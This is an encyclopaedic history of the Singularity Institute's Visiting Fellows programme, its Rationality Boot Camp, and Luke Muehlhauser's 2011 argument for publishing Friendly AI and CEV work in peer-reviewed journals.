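# The Singularity Institute's Visiting Fellows programme and its first push into academic publishing, 2009–2014

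## The Singularity Institute and its research before 2009

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was an American non-profit that worked on the dangers of very advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. For most of its first decade, it published its ideas on its website and on mailing lists and blogs. After a trial with interns in summer 2008, it began housing volunteers as Visiting Fellows in 2009. In the same years, its staff and volunteers started writing for conferences, edited books and journals, often with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

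People who agreed about the danger disagreed about whether academic papers were worth the trouble. Some wanted them because scholars would take them seriously. Others thought that blog posts and working papers did the same job sooner, and some doubted that papers alone would ever show the institute to be competent. They were all arguing against the background of what the institute had already written, and in what form. Most of the testimony about those early years comes from Yudkowsky or the institute, but many of the old texts survive and can be used to check some of it.

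### From building AI to preventing harm from it

According to MIRI's own history, the founders first aimed to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They assumed that a mind more intelligent than people would also be more moral. Yudkowsky, who was twenty at the time, had already written *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which set out the technologies and resources needed to reach "the Singularity", the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, and proposed an institution to do the work.

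The plan was based on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good had described in 1965. Once an AI system is better than people at designing AI, it can improve itself or build a better successor, which can do the same, and the process might quickly lead to machines far beyond human ability. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) still relied on this reasoning and said that the resulting agents could bring unprecedented well-being if they had stable, beneficial goals. Nobody had observed an intelligence explosion, and the idea remained a hypothesis.

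Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky stopped believing that an AI's goals would turn out well on their own. He described the change in a series of blog posts in 2008, and *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index of the posts by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the last step to 2003. The central post is *My Naturalistic Awakening*, on the site Read the Sequences. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which also produces intricate designs but has no foresight. Then, for a science fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen. He looked for what the three had in common and arrived at the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that confines the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes. Such a process steers towards whatever goal it has and needs no conscience to do so. He concluded that the AI goal system he had designed in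 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky admits in the post that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years, so the dating rests on his memory alone. Written records match it only loosely. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose on the institute's tax form from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" seems to contradict his account of a late conversion. Yudkowsky explains that in 2001 he regarded Friendliness as a precaution a designer should add just to be sure, and that he only later came to think human survival depended on it.

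Friendly AI was his term for advanced AI whose goals are beneficial to humans and stay that way as the system changes itself. A very powerful AI with other goals would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded FHI, had analysed such risks as a class in a 2002 paper.

The institute wanted to prevent harm from AI but did not yet oppose developing it. It still intended to build the first self-improving system itself, safely, before anyone else built a dangerous one. In the policy chapter of his 2001 text on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

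### Where the ideas were in 2009

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) was the institute's fullest early statement. Yudkowsky called it "near-book-length", and the later typeset edition has 278 pages. He asked how to get AI systems that make real-world plans to benefit people and not harm them, even after they have improved far past the human level. From the start, he ruled out relying on the AI having limited intelligence or a false belief, because such a fix might work for a while and then fail completely, and the cautious assumption is that nobody can hold an AI in check by force. He therefore focused on the design of the goals themselves. He separated supergoals, which the system values for their own sake, from subgoals, which it values only as means. He then described ways this arrangement could fail, including "wireheading", in which an AI pursues its internal indicator of success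 instead of the thing the indicator was supposed to track.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned to what a Friendly AI should try to do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B. Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV, applies that distinction to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

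Yudkowsky proposed to track how far the extrapolation could be trusted by its "spread" (how unpredictable the result is), its "muddle" (how far a person's wishes contradict each other) and its "distance" (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now). A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%. If spread and muddle grew too large, the young AI was to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. He described the measures as ad hoc and expected to replace them. The two main objections in the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* are that nobody knows how to implement such a program and that human values might not converge however long one extrapolates them.

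The essay was much less formal than a journal article. Yudkowsky wrote that it should not become badly obsolete until late June, "when I plan to have an unexpected insight", then added an update saying that it had taken two days. He thought the text was still roughly right. Nick Tarleton, an associate of the institute, later rewrote the proposal in academic form.

Discussion took place on mailing lists, chiefly SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), which opened in February 2000 and covered transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. From 2006 Yudkowsky moved much of his writing to blogs, first *Overcoming Bias* and then LessWrong, a community site on rationality that started in 2009. The institute would draw most of its Visiting Fellows from LessWrong. His posts covered human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson argued on *Overcoming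 Bias* about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. They later republished the exchange, with additions, as a book of more than 700 pages.

Some of the sharpest criticism appeared in blog comments. Under Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to the whole strategy. He wrote that a small group that insisted on solving Friendliness first was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so others would probably build AI before it did and its work would probably not matter. He also thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness could not be added to an AI as a separate module, and that Friendly AI research was AI research that excluded unstable designs. Another commenter, Vladimir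 Nesov, added that building AI sooner is no advantage if the outcome is bad. Neither reply resolves Legg's point about the race, since a rival who ignores the danger can still build AI first.

### What an academic could do with this material

Librarians call such writing grey literature, meaning research released outside academic publishers, as technical reports, working papers or essays on an institute's website. It usually appears without peer review, in which other specialists assess a manuscript before it is accepted for a journal, conference or book. Peer review does not certify that a claim is true, but it does mean that somebody competent, other than the author and people close to him, has read the work and had the chance to object.

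The institute's texts were free online, but particular claims were hard to find in them. Three researchers gave a paper at the 2008 ETHICOMP conference on computer ethics arguing that "Friendly AI" would not work, so the idea had reached some scholars without a publisher's help. Yet in the same 2008 thread a reader, Tim Tyler, complained that hundreds of posts discussed "Friendly AI" and not one seemed to explain the term. The 2001 text explained it, and so did KurzweilAI's two-page article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which defines it in one sentence as an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity. If a regular reader of the blog had missed the explanation, a philosopher or computer scientist coming from outside had little chance of finding it.

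The institute's early work was hard to cite well. *Creating Friendly AI* went through eleven numbered versions between January and June 2001, some of which never went online, and grew from 187 to 909 kilobytes. The typeset edition is still dated 2001, but its reference list includes a paper from 2002 and a web page accessed in November 2012, so a scholar cannot tell from the text alone which words date from 2001. Yudkowsky also disowned his work quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* has a note saying that much of it became obsolete once the institute existed, and by his own count he stood by CEV for two days.

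Outsiders who wanted to check the work had little to go on besides the arguments. The typeset *Creating Friendly AI* lists twenty references, of which six are fiction and one is an article in an AI research journal. Its glossary takes up more than forty pages, largely because Yudkowsky had coined so many terms ("wisdom tournament", "supersaturated Friendliness"). In 2008, a commenter called Caledonian asked for a formal definition of "Friendly", or anything quantitative. Readers could not rely on Yudkowsky's credentials either, since he never attended college, as the interviewer notes in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

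The drafts received some informal criticism. When Yudkowsky (2001) announced the "open commentary" version of the Friendly AI text, he invited comments but asked people to read the list of frequently asked questions first. A year later, after he had put a draft on general intelligence online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked much like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky dismissed this at the time but later conceded that Gilliam had a point. Gilliam's criticism was as good as a referee's might have been, but it left no trace that outsiders could see, and Yudkowsky was free to ignore it.

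### The Oxford chapters and the people around them

Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press in 2008, were the one early exception on the subject of risk. One is about AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk, and the other is about the cognitive biases that distort people's judgement of such risks. The book is an edited volume, in which the editors choose the contributors and review their chapters. He had also written a chapter for Springer's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) at the editors' request, but it was about how general intelligence works.

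Scholars could find Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter on AI through a library catalogue and cite it by page, and its wording would not change. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed Friendly AI in the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook. The passage, which Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* reproduces, cites the chapter as "Yudkowsky (2008)". Yudkowsky had argued much the same at far greater length in 2001. One citation cannot prove that the venue made the difference, but it is better evidence than anyone's opinion about what professors read.

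Publication was slow: the Oxford chapters, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2005, took three years to appear. The Springer chapter, drafted in 2002, took five, and by then he had abandoned some of the thinking in it.

The Oxford chapters also came about through people the institute knew. The editors were Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and an encyclopaedia article, *Singularity Institute* (2011), lists Bostrom among the institute's advisers. Bostrom had founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, as a research group in which philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked on large questions about humanity's future. FHI shared the Singularity Institute's concern with existential risk but, unlike the institute, was part of a university.

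Yudkowsky was a Research Fellow, the institute's title for a paid staff researcher. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were also Research Fellows. Salamon recruited Visiting Fellows, and Shulman, who had contributed to the debate with Hanson, became one of the institute's most frequent authors. Michael Vassar was president from 2009 to 2012. Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in 2011 and stayed until 2015.

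MIRI today puts much of its effort into public outreach and calls for a halt to AI development. Its *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

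## How the Visiting Fellows programme worked, 2009–2011

The institute took its first summer interns in 2008 and started the Visiting Fellows programme in 2009, according to *SIAI* (2011), an unaffiliated LessWrong member's review of the institute's tax filings. One of the 2008 interns, who visited several times the following summer, remembered both years as fun and very educational.

In summer 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers shared a house in Santa Clara and worked on projects meant to reduce existential risk. Anna Salamon then opened the programme to applicants all year round. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) invited people to join the projects, learn with the group and think about what to do with their lives. The institute would pay for room and board, and for flights if needed, but it offered no stipend. In May 2010 it advertised again for that summer, with stays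 of one week to three months.

### Getting in

Salamon required applicants to be good at getting things done, to seriously aspire to rationality and to care passionately about reducing existential risk. They did not need a degree or experience in AI. She listed fourteen other traits that would count in an applicant's favour, though she did not expect anyone to have them all. These included "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" and a record of writing academic papers, but most of the others would have suited a small company or a campaign, such as management experience, marketing, web design, a legal background and reliability at mundane jobs. She also wanted people who differed from the typical LessWrong reader, because they might notice something the others had missed.

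People applied by sending one email that explained why they were interested and described their skills, with some evidence for them. They could also suggest projects. Salamon then decided whether to ask for more. She worried more about missing strong applicants than about receiving weak applications, since she knew of capable people who had not written because they doubted they were "good enough". She argued that reading one more email took her very little time, while missing a good person was a serious loss.

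Luke Muehlhauser, who later became executive director, was one of the people she had in mind. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled thinking he was not special enough to apply even for an unpaid fellowship, until Louie Helm, then a volunteer, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply.

Salamon's reasoning depended on the institute replying to applicants. In April 2011 an applicant complained, in the comments under *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, that the institute had not replied to an earlier fellowship application, and that it had taken several months and some pestering to learn that the institute did not need them at the time. Salamon apologised for not keeping fellowship applicants informed and said she would do so in future.

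Some fellows joined after a personal conversation. In *Travel diary, days 38-47*, Kaj Sotala interviewed Mike Blume, who had joined in summer 2009 and was still there the following spring. Blume had been a doctoral student in physics at Santa Barbara when he found Yudkowsky's posts through links on Reddit. He became a fairly well-rated author on LessWrong and met Salamon when she organised a readers' meeting in his town. The next day she argued to him that, because billions of people could die, a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it was worth as much as saving millions for certain. He took a leave of absence from his department and moved to Santa Clara, and he later gave up the doctorate. Salamon's multiplication is correct, but her conclusion depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, and Blume mentions no reason to think that one more volunteer would improve humanity's chances by that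 much.

Recruiting this way limited who came. One LessWrong reader replied to the December call that he would find it hard to take a month off work without pay, and another said he would not have enough free time at once for a year and a half. A third asked why an institute with such a difficult and dangerous goal was looking for talent among amateurs on a blog rather than at Google, Intel or IBM. The terms suited students, people between jobs and people willing to give up a holiday, but would not have attracted many established researchers, who had salaries to lose and little reason to want to live in a shared house.

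### Life in the house

Blume liked living there. People left dishes in the sink and the shopping trips were daunting, but he could put some food in a pot and feed ten people for a night, and there was interesting conversation at all hours. When he arrived, only Salamon could drive the house's one car, which had a manual gearbox, so Blume got his driving licence at 24 to help. He also looked after the computers and set up a private copy of LessWrong where residents could discuss projects, with a secure network for people working elsewhere.

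Fellows were largely free to do what they wanted. Sotala wrote that he and some others had found this hard to adapt to, although he had come to prefer it. In spring 2010 the house introduced a points system as a rough guide to which projects were most valuable, but people still picked their own. Blume thought the system was a good idea but had not used it.

Yudkowsky had little to do with the programme. One visitor who stayed for two weeks doubted that Yudkowsky knew he was there. Yudkowsky came to the house one week in 2010 to see whether he would write more of his book on rationality with people watching. This worked well enough that he asked Sotala to sit with him on other days, and on the first of those he broke his record for words written in a day. Jasen Murray, who ran the programme in its later period, advertised for rationalists with skills outside the group's usual range who would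 volunteer to teach.

Michael Vassar, the institute's president, compared the house to a university, and Blume agreed with him. Blume thought the programme existed mainly to make people more capable, more rational and more aware of existential risk, and to start a community that would keep working on the problem. He thought it did this fairly well, but he wanted better methods for making people disciplined, organised and productive, areas where he had been weak himself.

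Other fellows were just as enthusiastic. A Swedish software developer who spent five weeks of his holiday there in 2009 called his companions the smartest and most dedicated people he had ever met. The visitor who came for two weeks compared his stay to one long LessWrong meeting and felt that he was now "in the network". These accounts are believable about the company and the conversation, but they are poor evidence of what the programme achieved, because several of the writers were replying to the institute's own recruiting notices and people who had a bad time had little reason to join in. A LessWrong reader raised the same concern about the training camp that followed, arguing that people who have put a lot of effort into something alongside others are tempted to keep quiet when it does not work for them.

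### How much of the work was research

Salamon described six kinds of project as a representative sample, and two of them were research. Fellows could work on decision theory, anthropic inference (how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer) and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". They could also write conference and journal papers to "seed academic literatures" on AI risk. She suggested topics such as how quickly an AI might go from human ability to far beyond it, the economics of AI software engineering, and what share of the goal systems that could easily arise would be foreign to human values.

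The other four were mostly writing and publicity. Fellows could help plan a popular book, improve the LessWrong wiki or write posts for the site, or produce popular articles and videos about AI risk. By December 2009 Salamon was also looking for fellows to edit and publicise The Uncertain Future, a website that calculated forecasts from visitors' own probabilities for various events.

Blume's year suggests that even a fellow with scientific training might do little research. In summer 2009 he helped two others with a paper, learned some economics and did some mathematical modelling. He concluded that he should not specialise in papers, because others in the house were much more productive at writing them, and he moved to technical support. By spring 2010 he was working for Rolf Nelson, who was building a book-review website called Honest AI, and was looking for a permanent job in software.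 He reckoned that a steady salary would let him pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns.

Another fellow's month included teaching someone to program in C, helping with a grant application to the National Science Foundation, proofreading, and preparing for the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. The fellow also wrote a rough draft of a paper on AI and Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. The Swedish developer worked on the Summit's website and The Uncertain Future, and on papers with Carl Shulman and another fellow.

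By early 2011 research seems to have taken up more of the programme. The fellows were working on how to model Friendliness in an AI and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, which may bear on humanity's chances of settling the stars. They were also trying to formalise and revise updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. But this account comes from Murray and his colleagues, who were describing the programme to a charity evaluator and had good reason to emphasise the research.

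Shulman was less satisfied. In 2011 he explained what had happened to the papers that the institute had advertised to donors the year before. He said the institute had seriously underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on them through the fellowship and by other means. Versions of many of the papers did eventually appear, but after long delays, and the promised system for reporting progress had failed badly. His judgement is the most useful on this question because he was an insider with no obvious motive to disparage the programme, and he was comparing results with a plan. Research was probably a minority of what the fellows did, although a few of them did a good deal of it.

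### What it cost

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Murray and other staff in February 2011. They put the programme's cost at about $15,000 a month. Over a full year that would be $180,000, more than a third of the institute's total spending of about $500,000. For comparison, the salaries of Yudkowsky, Vassar, Salamon and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, came to roughly $226,000. All these numbers were estimates given in conversation, and Karnofsky published them as such.

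Staff gave two conflicting accounts of pay in the interview. They first said that all the fellows, and Murray, received room and board plus $1,500 a month, then said that only Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk received the money and everyone else got just room and board. Murray read the notes and commented on them but left both statements in. The second account is much more likely to be right, because it fits Salamon's offer of "no other stipend" and Muehlhauser's description of himself as unpaid. It also fits the total better, since paying ten people $1,500 each would have used up the whole $15,000 and left nothing for rent.

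Staff also told Karnofsky that the programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". This could be true, and Blume's plan to support interns out of a programmer's salary shows how it might have happened. But staff did not list the donations or explain how they decided which ones were due to the programme. Someone who cared enough about AI risk to spend a summer in Santa Clara might have donated anyway.

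A rough check suggests that the claim was bold. The institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. That leaves $250,000 to $450,000 from every other source, including the Summit. If the fellowship cost $180,000 that year and donations nearly covered it, fellows and the people they attracted must have supplied roughly 40 to 70 per cent of the remainder. The programme may have been cheaper in some months, which would lower the share.

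The tax filings do not show the fellowship's cost separately. *SIAI* found that they grouped the fellowship with the Summit and other activities under programme expenses, and put part of the cost in another category. Its author was impressed by the institute's finances and decided to donate, but advised the institute to itemise its spending on each programme.

### Rationality Boot Camp and the end of the fellowship

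The programme left Santa Clara at the end of November 2010. The institute meant to move it to a larger, more permanent house in Berkeley, but the house was not ready. A traveller who hoped to visit on 9 January 2011 asked on LessWrong, in *where in the world is the siai house*, whether it still existed, and was told that the programme was in temporary quarters and to contact Murray.

The fellowship did not last much longer. In a comment on Karnofsky's notes, Murray wrote that its "current incarnation" would end at the end of March and that a training course would follow in June. He announced the course publicly that month in *Rationality Boot Camp*. He said the institute had learned a lot from the fellowship and wanted to try something different, but he did not explain why it had to stop.

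Fellows had come and gone when it suited them and chosen their own work, but participants in the new boot camp would arrive together, stay for ten weeks and follow a timetable six days a week, starting with meditation. Murray planned lectures, physical exercise, drawing lessons to train attention, and "Rejection Therapy", in which people make requests that they expect others to refuse, to get used to hearing no. He required applicants to have read at least some of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of posts on rationality. The institute again paid for room, board and flights. Murray's plan kept the part of the fellowship that Blume most wanted to improve but left out AI research, which had produced the papers.

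LessWrong readers liked the idea but doubted the plan. One calculated that ten weeks on an army basic training schedule came to 660 hours, compared with about 42 class hours in a standard college course. He asked whether Murray had enough material to fill the time, and suggested running a camp of a week or two first to find the problems. Others asked whether participants could refuse particular exercises. The organisers ran a shorter camp from 28 May to 4 June, but mainly because the house they had rented came with a free week. The shorter camp drew 112 applications for just over twenty places, while the full boot camp had room for ten. By then the institute was referring to "the old visiting fellows program".

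A participant described the opening of the boot camp in a blog post, *The first four days* (2011). On the second day the participant asked several strangers to swap T-shirts and went into at least three ice cream shops to ask for free ice cream. The participant, who often went without things in shops so as not to bother the shopkeeper, had very little trouble with the exercise and enjoyed it, but doubted that it was useful. In one of Salamon's sessions the group answered obscure trivia questions, compared their answers and reasons, and then guessed again, to learn how it feels to change one's mind on other people's evidence. Muehlhauser taught body language and had participants stare into each other's eyes for fifteen minutes. The participant enjoyed the company of the ten other people in the house, and expected to keep enjoying it, but was not yet convinced that the lessons would teach much.

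Murray had promised to test the exercises on participants, track the results and so begin a tradition of "evidence-based rationality training". With only ten participants, the results would have been very weak evidence. After the trivia game, the blogger noted that the group had kept no proper records, "which was probably a mistake". Salamon replied to the post that criticism was welcome, because the organisers were running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programmes. That was a fair reason for a first attempt, but a more modest aim than Murray had advertised.

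Murray resigned at the end of summer 2011 to pursue a business opportunity related to his interest in making people more effective. The institute did not drop rationality training when he left, but under its strategic plan most of that work would move to a separate organisation so that the institute could concentrate on AI.

Muehlhauser's own dates do not fit neatly with a closure in March 2011. By his account he was not yet an intern that month, and he moved to the Bay Area in April. Yet he later called himself a former "unpaid Visiting Fellow", and he described Murray as having run the programme until his resignation. He used "intern" and "Visiting Fellow" for the same few months, during which he also taught at both camps. Probably the organised programme did end in March, and the institute kept using the title for Muehlhauser, the best-known Visiting Fellow of 2011, who came afterwards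 as an individual volunteer. He became a paid researcher at the end of the summer and executive director before the end of the year.

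## The case for publishing in academic venues

The fullest argument for sending the institute's work to journals was Muehlhauser's March 2011 LessWrong post, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. He had left a job in IT because the institute had accepted him as a Visiting Fellow, and he moved to the Bay Area the next month. He had never published in a philosophy journal, largely, he said, because he had not tried, and he was passing on advice from people who had.

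Salamon had already asked fellows for journal papers in 2009, and a reader who welcomed Muehlhauser's post said that a handful of people on LessWrong had been calling for the same thing for a year or more. Muehlhauser added detailed reasons and a method. He estimated that he had read about 80 per cent of the literature in machine ethics, the academic study of how to make artificial agents behave ethically. He concluded that on the most important issues the field had not quite caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001.

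He blamed this partly on the institute, which after ten years had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals. He conceded that staying out of journals had let its researchers work faster, since they did not have to read hundreds of mostly useless papers. But machine ethicists could hardly build on work that nobody had written in their terms or published in their journals. His judgment of the field is one admirer's opinion, and some scholars, including the three researchers at the 2008 ETHICOMP conference, had heard of Friendly AI and rejected it.

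### Five reasons

Muehlhauser's first argument was about fundraising. He wrote that many donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would think the institute more valuable and credible if it published in journals. He named no such donors. The institute had recently raised at least $500,000 in a year without having published a journal article, so its existing supporters did not insist on them, although other donors might have.

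He also thought that journal articles would make the institute's views look "less cult-like", and there was some evidence for this. In April he posted the case against publishing, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, and a reader replied by pointing to an essay called *The Singularity as Religion*. Its author complained that many believers in the singularity seemed uninterested in writing for peer-reviewed journals, and compared their work to "cargo cult science", the physicist Richard Feynman's phrase for research that copies the outward forms of science without the substance. Another reader objected that the psychologists Feynman was criticising had published papers. Publication therefore doesn't guarantee quality, but the essay still supports Muehlhauser's point about reputation, because its author held the lack of papers against people like those at the institute.

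Readers of the April post also compared how often scholars cited Yudkowsky's work. One had just read a doctoral dissertation from Rutgers, which has a leading philosophy department. The dissertation cited *Creating Friendly AI* as an inspiration alongside books by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. This reader also knew of several papers that cited Yudkowsky's online tutorial on Bayes's theorem. Another replied that, on Google Scholar, both of his chapters in the Oxford volume already had more citations than the tutorial, although they were much more recent. This is only weak evidence for academic publication, since the chapters and the tutorial cover different subjects and the chapters appeared in an edited book.

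Muehlhauser also expected papers to save time. People kept asking why one could not just program an AI to maximise human happiness, and to understand the answer they had to read dozens of interdependent blog posts with unfamiliar vocabulary. A short article with references would give them one thing to read. This is a good argument for writing the article, but the article would work equally well on the institute's own website.

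He also hoped that some very able people would help with Friendly AI if they could read about it in their own terms. His example was Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a researcher interested in the same questions, who might never have heard of Yudkowsky or might not want to risk his time on work that had not passed peer review. A reader doubted that this was the obstacle, since *Time* and other magazines had mentioned Friendly AI and any curious machine ethicist could have looked it up. Muehlhauser answered that academics always have more to read than they have time for, so they use peer review as a filter. He said those who did open the CEV essay would run into strange terms, find no reply to well-known objections, and stop. If he was right, academics would open the work because a journal had approved it, but they would need clear terms and references to keep reading, and the institute could supply those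 without a journal.

His fifth and last reason, the only one that allowed for the institute being wrong, was that publication would invite criticism, some of it valid, which would help the institute correct its views.

The arguments about donors and credibility concern reputation, and they would hold even if reviewers never improved the papers. Outside help and criticism could improve the research itself, which matters more for an institute trying to prevent human extinction because it has more to gain from finding a mistake than from looking respectable. Getting that help still depends partly on reputation, since Lokhorst would have to be willing to read a paper before he could correct it.

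### Peer review

One reader of the April post made a better argument for journals than Muehlhauser had. The reader said that a pretty good paper has usually become a really good one by the time it appears, because the journal sends the author detailed criticisms and an invitation to revise. The reader also thought that peer review keeps authors honest. On his own website, an author can make unreasonable claims, misdescribe the positions he is attacking or discuss only the literature that suits him. Specialists will notice, but people from other fields may not, so they are right to give more weight to peer-reviewed papers.

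This applied especially to the institute, whose work drew on philosophy, computer science, economics and psychology, so almost every reader was a non-specialist in some part of it. Another reader, whose field was mathematics, said that his colleagues were more likely to look at a preprint once a major journal had accepted it, although the effect was not strong.

Some people took the argument for academic publishing too far. One reader reported a conference speaker's remark that work outside peer-reviewed journals deserves no more attention than the ramblings of the "Time Cube guy", a well-known internet crank. Others brought up Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, online in 2002 and 2003. His proof shows that work can be correct and important without a journal, but it is weak support for the institute doing the same. Perelman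 already had a reputation as a mathematician, and one reader wondered whether anyone would have noticed the proof if he had been "just some guy". Refereed accounts of the proof appeared later, and the Clay prize, which he turned down, required a solution to stand unchallenged in published form for a set period. The institute's writers were mostly unknown, and nobody could check their arguments about AI line by line as mathematicians check a proof.

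None of these readers had figures on how much reviewers improve a paper, and the value of peer review is still disputed. Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review* concedes that plenty of junk science gets into top journals but argues for strengthening the system. It discusses an attack on peer review by the essayist Adam Mastroianni, who calls the system a "failed experiment".

### How to write for a journal

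According to Muehlhauser, the easiest way to get published is to be a respected academic with many publications and a post at a major university. He advises other authors to find one or two co-authors with those credentials.

Everyone else has to learn the style of English-language philosophy. Muehlhauser thought writing guides were not enough and that an author needed to read hundreds of articles, until they could hear when a sentence sounded wrong. He thought Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, was much closer to the standard style than the CEV essay but did not quite match it.

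Writers should use the vocabulary specialists already have. They may propose a new term, but only after explaining their argument in the old ones. They should open with a brief overview of the field, separate its questions and say which ones they will answer. They have to explain how other people have answered those questions and why another paper is needed, and cite the literature throughout.

Muehlhauser advised writers to send a good third draft to the philosophers whose work they discussed most. He expected replies within a month or two, because philosophers get much less attention than scientists and are usually interested in anything that engages with their work. He recommended that newcomers submit first to established but less prestigious journals, then move on to the major journals in their field as their record grew. For a paper on CEV, he counted *Minds and Machines*, *IEEE Intelligent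 Systems* and the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy* among the major ones. After a few successes there, they might try a general journal such as *Nous*, though he warned them not to get their hopes up. When a reader worried that people outside universities couldn't read the papers, Muehlhauser answered that the institute could post copies on its website if the journal agreed.

Muehlhauser admitted that much of this was "a godawful slog". For his own work on Friendly AI, he had downloaded every paper he could find under about ten keywords, skimmed them all and read the important ones closely. Volunteers with university access could fetch some of the papers, but he doubted they could share the writing, because hardly anyone has learned to think and write like an academic philosopher. He suggested pairing people who have brilliant ideas but dislike research with partners who enjoy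 it.

The institute had few such people. Yudkowsky replied that only he and Shulman could write papers of this kind, and that he was busy with a book. He thought a professor might be able to get this work out of a postdoctoral researcher among the Visiting Fellows, but that hiring one would not be easy. He also thought philosophers were the wrong audience.

### Rewriting *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

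To illustrate the method, Muehlhauser imagined that it was 2004 and he and Yudkowsky were writing the CEV essay for a journal. They would have started with the question of how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically. Only about two dozen works on this question existed then, under names such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics". Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky would have cited them and picked whichever name suited their purpose.

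They would then have dropped "volition", Yudkowsky's word for the sense in which Fred, in the diamond example, asks for box A but really wants box B. In terms philosophers already used, Fred wants a box as a means and the diamond as an end, and is mistaken about which box it is in. His informed desire is what he would choose if he knew the facts. The literature on informed desire is large and precise, and a journal would expect the authors to adopt one of its definitions and cite the people who use it.

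"Extrapolation" was harder, because Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had used the word for two different things. Telling Fred where the diamond is corrects a belief about means without changing his ends. But CEV also asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", and a different upbringing can change the ends themselves. Suppose Fred would have cared nothing for diamonds if he had grown up in wiser company. An AI that gives him neither box for that reason is acting on a wish he does not have and may never have, which is much harder to justify than handing him box B and giving him the diamond he wants.

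Muehlhauser also translated the essay's measures, turning "spread" into uncertainty and "muddle" into inconsistency. Where Yudkowsky wrote about how complex human wishes are, Muehlhauser wanted to cite neuroscientists who study pleasure and desire, such as Kent Berridge. He believed their results overwhelmingly supported Yudkowsky, but a good journal would want evidence, not just an appeal to the reader's intuitions.

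By Muehlhauser's account, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful and said he had left it out because the essay did not cover implementing CEV in enough detail to need it. But the distinction already matters when people are deciding whether they want such an AI at all. It is easy to find in Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where the question is what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, which would correct their beliefs, and also if they had better self-control or more ability to modify themselves, which could change their ends.

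Once CEV had a standard name, people could look up existing objections to it. Muehlhauser described it as an idealised-preference theory, which identifies what is good for people with what they would want under better conditions. A reader, Wei Dai, did a quick search and found that some of his own objections to CEV were standard objections to such theories. Muehlhauser replied that CEV was the most ambitious theory of this kind he had seen and "probably more problematic because of it". He had tried to read the CEV essay a few times but had been too confused to keep going until he fully understood it.

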